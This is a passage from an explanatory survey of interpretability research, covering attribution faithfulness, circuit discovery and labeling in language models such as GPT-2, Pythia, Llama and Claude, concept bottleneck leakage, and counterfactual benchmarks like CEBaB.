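Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, applied SHAP and two gradient-based methods to SAE features in GPT-2 Small. They trained probes on the features to tell positive movie reviews from negative ones, and used each method to estimate which features mattered. Then they ablated and steered the features in the language model itself and measured the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful".

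When the probe was a small neural network, the three methods' rankings of 116 features correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the steering effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. None of the methods reliably predicted whether steering a feature would make the model more positive or more negative. Agreement between methods is therefore little evidence that any of them has found the features that drive the model's output.

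This is a hard test for the methods because they explain the probe, whereas the interventions measure effects on the language model. A feature can help a probe recognize a negative review without influencing what GPT-2 writes next, so some of the disagreement reflects the difference between encoding a concept and using it. The same problem affects any explanation of a language model that relies on attributions for a probe.

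Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so they knew where the change in sentiment came from. When they added a positive or negative clause, SHAP about 79 percent of the time ranked a feature whose activation had changed above one whose activation had not. When they deleted the one emotional word in a sentence, this fell to 52 percent, close to chance. They suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, changing each too little to detect.

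Attributions averaged over many reviews predicted the direction of a feature's effect on a particular sentence less well than attributions computed for that sentence. Even the sentence-level attributions correlated only weakly with the signed effect of ablation among the features active on the sentence, at 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural probe.

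## Explaining one output as a circuit of labeled units

Few outputs depend on a single unit, so researchers usually explain an output by looking for a circuit, a small set of units and the connections between them, and describing it as a series of steps. For example, when a language model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", units for Dallas might activate units for Texas, which might then activate units that promote "Austin".

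Most current methods build such an explanation in the same order:

1. Use attribution to estimate how much each unit contributed to the output.
2. Keep the units with the largest contributions.
3. Estimate how much these units contributed to each other's activations, and keep the strongest connections.
4. Group the units that seem to do the same job.
5. Label the groups.
6. Change a group's activations and check whether the output changes as its label implies.

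A computer can carry out the first three steps and score the result. Grouping and labeling have mostly relied on human judgment, and mistakes there don't affect the usual scores.

### Faithfulness and completeness

The two standard scores for a circuit come from ablation. In the notation of Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, $m$ measures the behavior to be explained, such as how far the model prefers "are" to "is" after "The parents". $M$ is the whole model, $C$ is the circuit, and $M \setminus C$ is everything except the circuit. To find $m(C)$, researchers ablate every unit outside the circuit and average the behavior over many inputs. $m(\emptyset)$ is the behavior when they ablate all the units. Then

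$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it reproduces the behavior on its own. Lower completeness is better, despite the name, and a perfect circuit scores 0 because none of the behavior remains without it.

Suppose "are" leads "is" by 4.0 in the whole model and by 0.2 with every unit ablated. With only the circuit working it leads by 3.6, and with everything but the circuit working it leads by 0.7. Then

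$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{3.6 - 0.2}{4.0 - 0.2} \approx 0.89, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{0.7 - 0.2}{4.0 - 0.2} \approx 0.13$$

The two duplicate snow units from the discussion of ablation show why both scores are necessary. A circuit containing only unit A gives the full "ski resort" score of 3, so its faithfulness is 1. But unit B also gives the full score without A, so the circuit's completeness is 1, the worst possible result. The circuit reproduces the output but omits unit B, which was half of what produced it.

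Neither formula includes the labels, which make up most of the explanation a person reads. A circuit can therefore be faithful in this sense even if every label on it is wrong.

### Scores that depend on the ablation

Both scores also depend on what replaces the ablated activations. In the invented ski example, the score is 0.1 times the "snow" activation plus 3 times the "trees" activation, and the photograph has activations of 4 and 1. Suppose a researcher uses mean ablation with averages taken from forest photographs, where "snow" averages 0 and "trees" averages 1:

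| Circuit | Score with zero ablation | Faithfulness | Score with mean ablation | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both units | 3.4 | 1 | 3.4 | 1 |
| Only "trees" | 3.0 | 0.88 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Only "snow" | 0.4 | 0.12 | 3.4 | 1 |
| Neither unit | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |

Under zero ablation, the "trees" unit accounts for nearly all of the score. Under mean ablation, "snow" accounts for everything that makes the score higher than an ordinary forest's, and "trees" accounts for none of it. Both results are correct because the two methods measure different things.

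*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* finds that scores for circuits in real language models are also sensitive to small changes in the ablation method, and concludes that the scores partly reflect the researchers' choices. A faithfulness score of 0.9 therefore means little unless the researchers also report the comparison they used.

### Circuits of SAE features

Marks and colleagues looked for circuits of SAE features in Pythia-70M. They added an error term to each SAE's reconstruction to cover whatever the SAE missed. This preserves the model's activations in full. An error term can be part of a circuit just as a feature can, but nobody can label it. In these SAEs, the errors accounted for 1 to 15 percent of the variance in the activations.

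The researchers tested four kinds of sentence in which the model must choose between a singular and a plural verb. They used pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. They estimated each feature's effect by multiplying the change in its activation by the gradient, which they averaged over ten steps between the two activations for better accuracy. Circuits with fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's preference for the right verb in new sentences, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. Ablating a few parts of the feature circuits eliminated the preference.

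These are good results. Che and Li later found that copying agreement features between singular and plural phrases had nearly the full expected effect. But some of the faithfulness comes from the error terms. When Marks and colleagues removed those in the residual stream, the model's performance fell sharply. They also measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onward, because earlier layers respond to particular words and the test sentences used different words.

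Circuits small enough for people to read did much worse. For sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues raised the threshold for inclusion until only 86 features and error terms were left, few enough to annotate by hand. They describe two routes through this circuit. In one, features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. In the other, features that detect the clause's boundaries help move this information to the end of the clause, where the model predicts the verb. This account is plausible, but the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, so even if every label is right, the circuit reproduces only about a fifth of the behavior.

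Another of their experiments gives better evidence for the labels. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting either profession or gender. They found a circuit of 67 features and read examples of what activated each one and which words it affected. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession and ablated them. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier's accuracy on profession rose from 61.9 to 88.5 percent. The share of its answers that matched the person's gender fell from 87.4 to 54.0 percent, close to chance.

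Here the researchers interpreted the features before they saw the effect of removing them. Removing the features they chose worked as well for predicting profession as removing the 55 features that most affected predictions of gender on the balanced set. They couldn't repeat the experiment with neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. But the test is fairly coarse, because a label can be vague or partly wrong and still be good enough to tell a feature about gender from one about nursing.

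A circuit found from many inputs can also mix several mechanisms. Marks and colleagues automatically grouped places where Pythia predicts similar words, and one group contained predictions of "to". The circuit for that group included a feature that promotes "to" after words that often come before an infinitive, and another that promotes "to" after the object of a verb or preposition. An explanation of one "to" prediction could therefore list a feature that did not contribute to it.

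### Tracing single answers in Claude

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a method for explaining one output on one prompt. They applied it to a small 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. They used a cross-layer transcoder instead of an SAE, and trained it to reproduce what the model's layers of neurons compute. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.

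When the researchers substitute these features for the neurons, they get what they call a replacement model. In the 18-layer model, the best replacement agreed with the original on the most likely next token for about 50 percent of prompts, in a test that left out easy predictions. To explain a particular prompt, they therefore add an error term wherever the features fall short. They also hold fixed the model's attention patterns, which determine the tokens that each attention head reads from, along with its rescaling of activations. The replacement then gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and the input to each feature is a simple sum:

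$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $h_t$ is the total input to feature $t$, $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection between them on this prompt. Tokens and error terms contribute in the same way. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 2 to that feature's input. A diagram of these contributions is called an attribution graph.

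The replacement can match the original's output but compute it differently. For example, addition and multiplication both turn 2 and 2 into 4, but they turn 2 and 3 into 5 and 6. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a source of hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model.

One of their prompts was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". In the graph, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to features that promote their initial letters, which lead to features for "say DAG". When the researchers reversed the sign of the activations for one of the words, the features for its initial letter became less active, as expected from the graph.

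When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one route through the graph carries the approximate size of the sum and another carries its last digit. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 made the model answer 98 instead of 95. This fits the graph, since the tens digit stayed the same and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18. But reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2. The experiments support the existence of two routes better than they support any exact account of what each computes.

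In broader tests, Ameisen and colleagues ablated features and measured how much other features changed. These measurements had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence predicted from the graphs. The researchers also made the same changes to the replacement model and the original model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short steps than for long chains of influence.

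The tests of individual explanations were also somewhat lenient, because the researchers usually changed several features at once, tried different ranges of layers, and used the range with the largest effect.

### What the graphs leave out

A full attribution graph is too large to read. Ameisen and colleagues remove the less influential features, which typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes (features, tokens and error terms) and reduces the share of behavior explained by about 20 percent. People then group similar features by hand and draw a simplified diagram of the most interesting part. The researchers deliberately did not measure how much of the output these diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out necessary but "boring" features, such as one for "this is a math problem". Leaving these out makes the diagram easier to follow, but readers can't tell from it how much of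 the computation is missing.

In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues present case studies of Haiku, including the question about Dallas. They estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published cases are a selection of successes.

Many of the failures involve attention. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the model may predict "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promoted the answer, but not that the model attended to it because the word before it was also "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the option marked "(B)" but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.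 Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) have since developed a way to explain attention patterns in terms of features and add this information to the graphs.

The graphs can also fail because of missing features. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters, which it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

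A feature can also matter because it is inactive, but the graphs normally show only active features. For example, the model may answer a question because features for a familiar name have suppressed its "can't answer" features. The researchers found this suppression by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up Michael Batkin. Someone who looked only at the graph for the familiar name wouldn't know which inactive features to look for.

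The labels can be wrong even when the graph is right. Addition features are unusually easy to label, because researchers can check each one on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. When Ameisen and colleagues labeled these features from ordinary text instead, they made many mistakes. For example, they labeled one feature "the sum ends in 5" when it detected a number ending in 6 added to a number ending in 9. Both labels fit 36 + 59, and the feature's connections would be the same under either, but only the wrong label predicts that the feature is also active on 31 + 54. The researchers expect features in less orderly subjects, such as the many related to refusal, to be harder to label.

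Labels can also make features seem more general than they are. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during." A true "say 'during'" feature would be active on all of them, but they found no feature that was. They deal with this by grouping features, but the label then describes the group better than any one feature in it.

On Neuronpedia, researchers from five organizations present replications and extensions of the earlier work on these graphs. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering the feature will change the model's behavior.

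### Circuits of ordinary neurons

SAEs and transcoders both leave errors that no one can label. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* avoids this problem by building circuits from the model's own neurons. Its main finding is that about 200 of the roughly 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B are enough for almost perfect faithfulness and completeness on the agreement sentences that Marks and colleagues used. The researchers chose the neurons using 300 sentence pairs of each kind and tested them on 40 new pairs.

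The finding seems to contradict Marks and colleagues, who needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half of the behavior in a much smaller model. The results differ partly because the two papers use the word "neuron" differently. Marks and colleagues used the coordinates of each layer's output, which mix together the activations of individual neurons. In Llama, using the activations before this mixing made circuits about 100 times smaller.

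The other reason is a better attribution method, called RelP. It computes gradients as if each nonlinear step were multiplication by a fixed number, so that contributions add up to the output. Where the model multiplies two quantities, RelP halves the gradient. For example, if the output is $a \times b$, with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, multiplying each quantity by its gradient gives $2 \times 3 = 6$ for $a$ and $3 \times 2 = 6$ for $b$. These add up to 12, but the output is 6. Halving the gradient gives each quantity a contribution of 3. With RelP, neurons did about as well as SAE features.

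In two sizes of Gemma 2, the activations before mixing again gave much smaller circuits than the layers' outputs did, and the results were similar to those for SAE features. In Llama, neurons gave the smallest circuits with either mean or zero ablation in a version of the test that found circuits from single sentences. The ranking of the methods therefore doesn't seem to depend on the type of ablation, although the exact scores may. However, the circuits contain only neurons. The attention heads kept working throughout, so these 200 neurons can't explain how the model decides which words to read from.

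A list of 200 neurons also doesn't yet explain the output. When the researchers started with the top 1,000 neurons and removed connections instead of neurons, a circuit with about 100,000 connections reached a faithfulness of more than 0.8. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

The labels are a further problem. The researchers examined a circuit of 500 neurons for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", using labels that a language model had written earlier. (Neurons in Llama can have positive or negative activations, and each sign has its own label.) They also read the text that activated some of the most important neurons most strongly and described what they saw:

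| Neuron | Part of its automatic label | The researchers' description |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 30, 11158 | "it" and "may" | Singular nouns and third-person pronouns |
| Layer 30, 13476 | Names of scholars | The end of phrases like "Chen and Sandino"; plural forms in other languages |
| Layer 19, 12056 | The token "podem" | Plural subjects in English; forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese |
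| Layer 17, 4140 | Qualities or categories | Plural nouns in several languages |

The researchers consider the labels relevant to the task, and some of the others mention plurals or pronouns, but many of the automatic labels don't mention grammatical number. A reader who had only the labels in the second column would conclude that Llama chose "have" because of scholars' names and the token "podem", and might not realize that the neurons were tracking singular and plural. The circuit's nearly perfect scores would be the same whichever column the explanation used.

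The researchers' own descriptions are more convincing, but they wrote them knowing that the circuit was for subject–verb agreement. Someone who expects plurals may notice them in a list of examples and overlook other patterns.

### Choosing 23 neurons out of 257

The same paper traces how the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B answers the question about Dallas. The researchers kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5 percent of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens, except for 12 that appeared in every circuit, which left 257. They picked 23 of these with "particularly meaningful descriptions" and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

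Researchers tested each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fit the group's supposed role. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capital of another state. Changing the "state" group didn't change the top answer. This may mean the group does little, or that other neurons compensate for the change.

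These results would be hard to explain if the labels were meaningless. But the 23 neurons are only 9 percent of those traced, and the researchers chose them because their labels fit the explanation. Changing the chosen groups shows that they can affect the answer, but it doesn't measure how much the answer depends on the other 234 neurons. A complete account might include routes to "Austin" that don't pass through Texas, or neurons whose effects have no simple description.

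Choosing neurons by label also makes a coherent story more likely, even when the labels are poor. If one label in eleven seemed relevant to geography or capitals by chance, a list of 257 would contain about 23 such neurons. A neuron labeled "various Texas locations" is unlikely to be in this circuit by chance, but some of the choices are less clear. The "Dallas" group includes a neuron that responds mainly to Houston, and the "say Austin" group includes one labeled as responding to words ending in "un".

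The six groups match the categories that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude, which the researchers call striking because the model and the units are both different. The match is some evidence that the two models solve the problem in similar ways, but it would be stronger evidence if the researchers had sorted the neurons without knowing the earlier categories.

A test of one neuron in the "say a capital" group is more persuasive. The researchers chose the neuron with the highest attribution in the group and varied its activation between zero and twice its usual value on 50 questions about different cities. On most questions, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". Huang and colleagues had found no single neuron with such an effect in GPT-2 XL. Because the test covers many questions and avoids extreme activations, it is good evidence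 that this neuron helps the model get from a state to its capital. The neuron's automatic label, "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals", identifies the right subject but doesn't describe this role.

### Automatic labels for groups of neurons

Automating the process would prevent people from picking only the neurons that suit a story. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates both the grouping and the labeling. For each neuron in a circuit, the method estimates which words in the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation and which possible answers the neuron promotes or suppresses. It then groups neurons that are similar in both respects. A language model writes one label for what activates each group and another for the group's effect on the answers, and another model combines the labels into a short summary.

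The researchers first compared automatic labels with a human expert's on eight groups of neurons that people had already chosen for the Dallas question. They scored labels much as OpenAI had, but had the language model predict each group's input or output contributions instead of its activations. The automatic labels averaged 0.774 for inputs, close to the expert's 0.779, and 0.812 for outputs, above the expert's 0.648. The automatic labels had an advantage in this comparison because each was the best-scoring of 20 attempts.

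Next, Arora and colleagues ran the whole process on questions about state capitals, sorting the neurons into 64 groups. They set one group at a time to zero and recorded the probabilities of the model's answers to the Dallas question:

| Group set to zero | Probability of "Austin" | Most likely other answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | |
| "capital city first token" | Below 0.2% | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |
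| "Dallas Texas" | 52.7% | Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
| "not[southern capitals]" | 98.4% | Texas 1.2%, Oklahoma 0.1% |
| "western state capitals" | 96.5% | Texas 1.4%, The 0.8% |

A label that begins with "not" means that the group suppresses the answers it names. The first three groups had the effects their labels suggest, and nobody had selected them in advance, which is an improvement on choosing neurons by hand. But of the 25 groups tested on this question, only one changed the top answer when removed alone, and most had almost no effect. The researchers single out the few that had more effect, so they are still doing some selection.

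The paper also gives two sets of short labels for the same numbered groups, one with the ablation results and one with the full descriptions:

| Group | Label with the ablation results | Label with the full description |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | western state capitals | Montana capitals |
| 8 | not[factual city answers] | not[Phoenix Arizona] |
| 13 | Oklahoma Tulsa | Ohio Oklahoma |
| 14 | Huntington state names | West North |

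Some of these pairs could describe different aspects of one group, but others imply different behavior. If group 8 suppresses correct city names in general, removing it should make the model more likely to answer "Columbus" to a question about Ohio. If it mainly suppresses "Phoenix" and "Arizona", removing it should have little effect on that answer. An ablation on the Dallas question can't distinguish the two labels, because the neurons and their effects are the same under both. Researchers would have to write down what each label predicts for new questions and then test those predictions.

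### Training models to have simpler circuits

All these methods try to simplify a model after training. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) instead describes language models trained with most of their weights held at zero. Each neuron connects to only a few others, so circuits are smaller and easier to follow, and researchers need to leave less out of a diagram.

The restriction makes the models less capable for their size, and a simpler circuit can still have wrong labels. Such a circuit also doesn't explain the decisions of ordinary models, which may reach the same answers in other ways, so explaining why Llama answered "Austin" still requires tracing the circuit in Llama.

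## Tests on models and data where the true causes are known

Most of the tests described so far compare an explanation with an imperfect measurement. Ablation can understate a unit's effect because later layers compensate, and steering can overstate it. When an explanation and a measurement disagree, either could be wrong. Some researchers avoid this problem by using cases where they know the right answer in advance, because they trained the units to represent particular concepts, rewrote the inputs, or built the network themselves.

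### Networks that decide from named concepts

A concept bottleneck model has labeled units by design. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes a network in two parts. One part, $g$, turns an input such as a knee x-ray into scores for named concepts such as "bone spurs". The other, $f$, predicts an answer such as arthritis severity from those scores alone:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

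Researchers train $g$ on inputs that people have labeled with the true concepts $c$. Every score that $f$ receives has a name, so a list of the scores looks like a faithful explanation by construction.

That depends partly on how the model is trained. In independent training, $f$ learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, $f$ learns from the scores that the finished $g$ produces. In joint training, both parts learn together, so training can adjust $g$'s scores to make $f$'s answers more accurate.

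Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained models with a single concept each to grade arthritis in x-rays. For comparison, they gave a predictor the true value of the same concept. If a score contained only its concept, it shouldn't allow much better predictions than the true value does. The table gives the typical error in the grade (lower is better) for three of the ten concepts and for all ten together:

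| Training | Concept 1 | Concept 7 | Concept 10 | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, the unit for concept 10 alone predicted the grade almost as well as all ten units, although the concept's true value predicts the grade poorly. Most of the useful information in that unit was therefore not about concept 10. An explanation that named the concept would be wrong about the cause, even though the model had only that unit to decide from. The effect depends on how much weight joint training gives to predicting concepts correctly. Independent and sequential training stayed much closer to the true values, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only kind that works as intended.

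Even with independent training, a unit may not respond to the part of the image its name suggests. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel influences a score, on models that identify birds. The "wing pattern" score depended on the whole bird, and the "leg color" score did not depend on the leg. One possible reason is that every training photograph of a species had the same concept labels, so a network could predict leg color by recognizing the species. Margeloiu and colleagues caution that saliency maps may not be suited to this kind of model.

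### A wing-color score that reveals the species

A concept score is usually a number between 0 and 1, and the extra information can hide in its decimals. Suppose a model has to tell four equally common species apart using only a score for "black wings":

| Species | Black wings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Raven | yes | 0.99 |
| Grackle | yes | 0.91 |
| Robin | no | 0.09 |
| Sparrow | no | 0.02 |

The score is right for every bird when rounded to 0 or 1, so a test of concept accuracy would show no errors. The true wing color alone narrows the choice to two species, which allows 50 percent accuracy, but with cutoffs on the score at 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95, the model can name the right species every time. The explanation "Raven, because it has black wings" is plausible and true of the bird, but it omits the 0.08 difference in score that separated the raven from the grackle. The hidden information also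 interferes with corrections. If a person confirms that the grackle has black wings by setting its score to 1, the model changes its answer to "raven".

Researchers call this leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, introduced two measures of it. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives a formula for the leakage between a concept and the answer, which amounts to

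$$\text{leakage} = \frac{R_{\text{score}} - R_{\text{true}}}{U}$$

Here $U$ is the uncertainty about the answer before any concept is known, $R_{\text{score}}$ is how much of it the score removes, and $R_{\text{true}}$ is how much the true concept removes. Negative results count as zero. With four equally common species, $U$ is 2 bits. The true wing color removes 1 bit and the score removes both bits, so the leakage is $(2-1)/2 = 0.5$. The other measure compares pairs of concepts. It is above zero when two scores share more information than the true concepts do.

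In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found leakage even with sequential training. They took pictures of handwritten digits, left out all the fours and fives, and trained a model to tell odd from even using the two concepts "is a four" and "is a five". The true value of both was always "no", so the model should have been right 50 percent of the time, but it was right 69 percent of the time. The concept scores still varied slightly from image to image, and the variation roughly followed the main way the digits differed.

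An obvious remedy is to round the scores. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with meaningless concepts. They drew random boundaries through the space of images and labeled each image by the side it fell on, then trained models to tell odd digits from even ones:

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with yes-or-no values | Accuracy with scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
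| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Rounding helps, but a hundred meaningless yes-or-no answers still contain a lot of information about an image, so high accuracy is not evidence that the named concepts are relevant to the task.

Leakage is worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another test, the task was to predict whether at least two of three numbers were positive, but only two of the numbers had labeled units. If those two have the same sign, they determine the answer. Otherwise, it depends on the third. A model that used only the two true signs could be right at most 75 percent of the time. A jointly trained model was right more than 90 percent of the time, because the scores of its two labeled units each also carried information about the third number. Adding an unlabeled unit for the missing concept didn't prevent the leakage.

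### Random words as concepts

Having people label concepts is expensive, so many newer models take a list of concepts written by a language model and use an image-text model such as CLIP to score each image against it. The words on the list can be almost irrelevant. In an experiment on bird species, *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) replaced descriptions written by GPT-3 with random English words. With 512 concepts, the random words gave the same accuracy as the descriptions, but with 64 they did much worse.

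Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain how this can happen. Many of these models compute each concept score as a weighted sum of the image network's activations $z$, and each class score as a weighted sum of the concept scores. Two weighted sums in a row amount to one:

$$\hat{y} = W_f W_c\, z = W z$$

For example, suppose the best class score is $3z_1 + z_2$. Let the concept called "handle" be $a = z_1 + z_2$ and the concept called "record" be $b = z_1 - z_2$. Then $2a + b = 3z_1 + z_2$, so the model can compute the best score from these two concepts whatever their names are. Tapli and colleagues trained such models to sort photographs into 100 classes, using terms from Roman law or random strings of letters as concepts. Models with either kind of concept reached more than 85 percent accuracy.

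Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a general version of this for concept scores computed with random weights. If there are $k$ concepts and $z$ has $d$ dimensions, the expected squared error in copying a class score $w \cdot z$ is at most

$$\lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of $z$ in its most variable direction. The limit falls steadily as concepts are added and reaches zero when there are as many concepts as dimensions. This fits the finding that random words work well in large numbers and badly in small ones.

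One proposed fix is to put a nonlinear step between the image network and the concepts, so that the two sums can no longer be combined into one. When Tapli and colleagues did this, irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points, to around 60 percent. Guessing would give 1 percent, so the change reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

Srivastava and colleagues instead limit the average number of concepts that contribute to each class. Their own model, VLG-CBM, uses an object detector to check which concepts are visible in the training images. They compared it with random weights at five concepts per class:

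| Images and underlying network | Random weights | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 59.7% |
| Birds, CLIP | 25.4% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 73.2% |
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 75.8% |

The limit separates real concepts from random ones well in the first three rows. In the last row, random weights came within 7 points of VLG-CBM and beat an earlier concept model, which scored 53.5 percent. When the underlying network already separates the classes well, five meaningless units per class can be enough to score close to a model with real concepts.

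A result in the same paper applies to any explanation that lists only the top few units. In four bird classifiers, Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five concepts with the largest weights for each species. This changed 49 percent of decisions in one earlier model, 81 percent in another and 98 percent in a third. It changed 0.12 percent in VLG-CBM, which they had trained with that limit. For the earlier models, a top-five list may name real contributors, but it often leaves out enough others to change the decision.

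Other proposals change the bottleneck. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds a part that predicts each unit's activation from its true concept, to limit what other information the unit encodes. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) arranges several bottlenecks in a hierarchy.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful. A model can't reliably recognize reptiles from a list of concepts that lacks "scales", and real concept lists nearly always have such gaps. Leakage can fill them, and people can still improve the model's answers by correcting its concepts, provided that training prepares the model for this. The paper adds that when the list is incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. That seems right about explaining why the animal is a reptile, but not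 about explaining the model's decision. A model that used only the listed concepts would make more mistakes, and the list would explain those mistakes too. Leakage can therefore make a model more accurate while making its explanation less faithful.

Real data is hard to use for these tests because its concept labels are often wrong or missing, so Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) generate their own data in *Measuring What Matters*. One of their benchmarks has pictures of fictional robots with nine body parts, and the researchers choose the rule that determines a robot's type from its parts. They can also give a model the true concepts directly, which shows whether a failure comes from detecting the concepts or from using them.

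Skirzyński and colleagues point out that some systems built on language models are also concept bottlenecks. The model answers fixed questions about an input, and a rule turns the answers into a decision. If a person writes the rule and it uses only yes-or-no answers, extra information can't leak through the decimal places of a score. The model may still base an answer on something other than the concept in the question.

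Ordinary language models have no such bottleneck, so these results apply to them only indirectly. But bottleneck units carry extra information even though they were trained to represent specific concepts. Neurons and SAE features are labeled only after training, so there is even less reason to expect them to carry information about the labeled concept alone.

### Restaurant reviews with one thing changed

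Researchers can find out how much a model's output depends on a concept in a text by changing only that concept and running the model again. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) had people edit 2,299 restaurant reviews to change what each review conveyed about the food, service, ambiance or noise, which brought the collection to 15,089 texts. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter", and the rating falls from four stars to two. Five people judged each aspect of each text and gave the text an overall rating.

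If $x$ is a review, $x'$ is its edited version and $N$ is a model that predicts ratings, the true effect of the edit on the model is $N(x') - N(x)$. An explanation method $E$ has to predict this effect without seeing $x'$. Its error is the average distance between prediction and effect over all the pairs in the collection $D$:

$$\text{error}(E) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,x') \in D} \text{Dist}\big(N(x') - N(x),\; E(x, c')\big)$$

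where $c'$ is the new value of the aspect. For example, if an edit lowers the predicted rating by 1.9 stars and the method predicted a drop of 1.2, the error for that pair is 0.7. Abraham and colleagues used the model's full list of probabilities for the five ratings instead of a single number, and scored the direction and size of the effect both together and separately.

The true effects show how a plausible explanation can differ from a faithful one. The table gives the average change in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive, in the ratings people gave and in those predicted by a version of BERT trained on reviews:

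| Aspect | People's ratings | BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

An explanation that put the effect of service at about one star would match what people think of restaurants but understate the model's dependence on service by almost a third.

Abraham and colleagues tested several published methods. One compares the model's average output on reviews with good and bad food. Restaurants with bad food may also have bad service, so this method can attribute some of the effect of the service to the food. TCAV is the closest of the methods to an explanation built from labeled units. It finds a direction in activation space that separates texts with a concept from texts without it, then uses the gradient to measure how sensitive the output is to that direction. Another method, INLP, removes the directions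 from which a concept can be read and measures how the output changes.

A simple baseline that doesn't look inside the model did best overall. To predict the effect of making the food bad in the lobster review, it picks another real review with bad food, good ambiance, bad service and no mention of noise, and runs the model on that. INLP tied with it at predicting the direction of the effect, and most of the other methods did worse on every measure.

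The comparison somewhat favored the baseline, which had estimates of every aspect of the review and used the new value of the edited one. TCAV had no information about whether the edit made the food better or worse, which accounts for some of its error. Skirzyński and colleagues list CEBaB among the datasets with noisy, missing and subjective concept labels, although in 99 percent of cases a majority of the raters agreed that the edit had its intended result.

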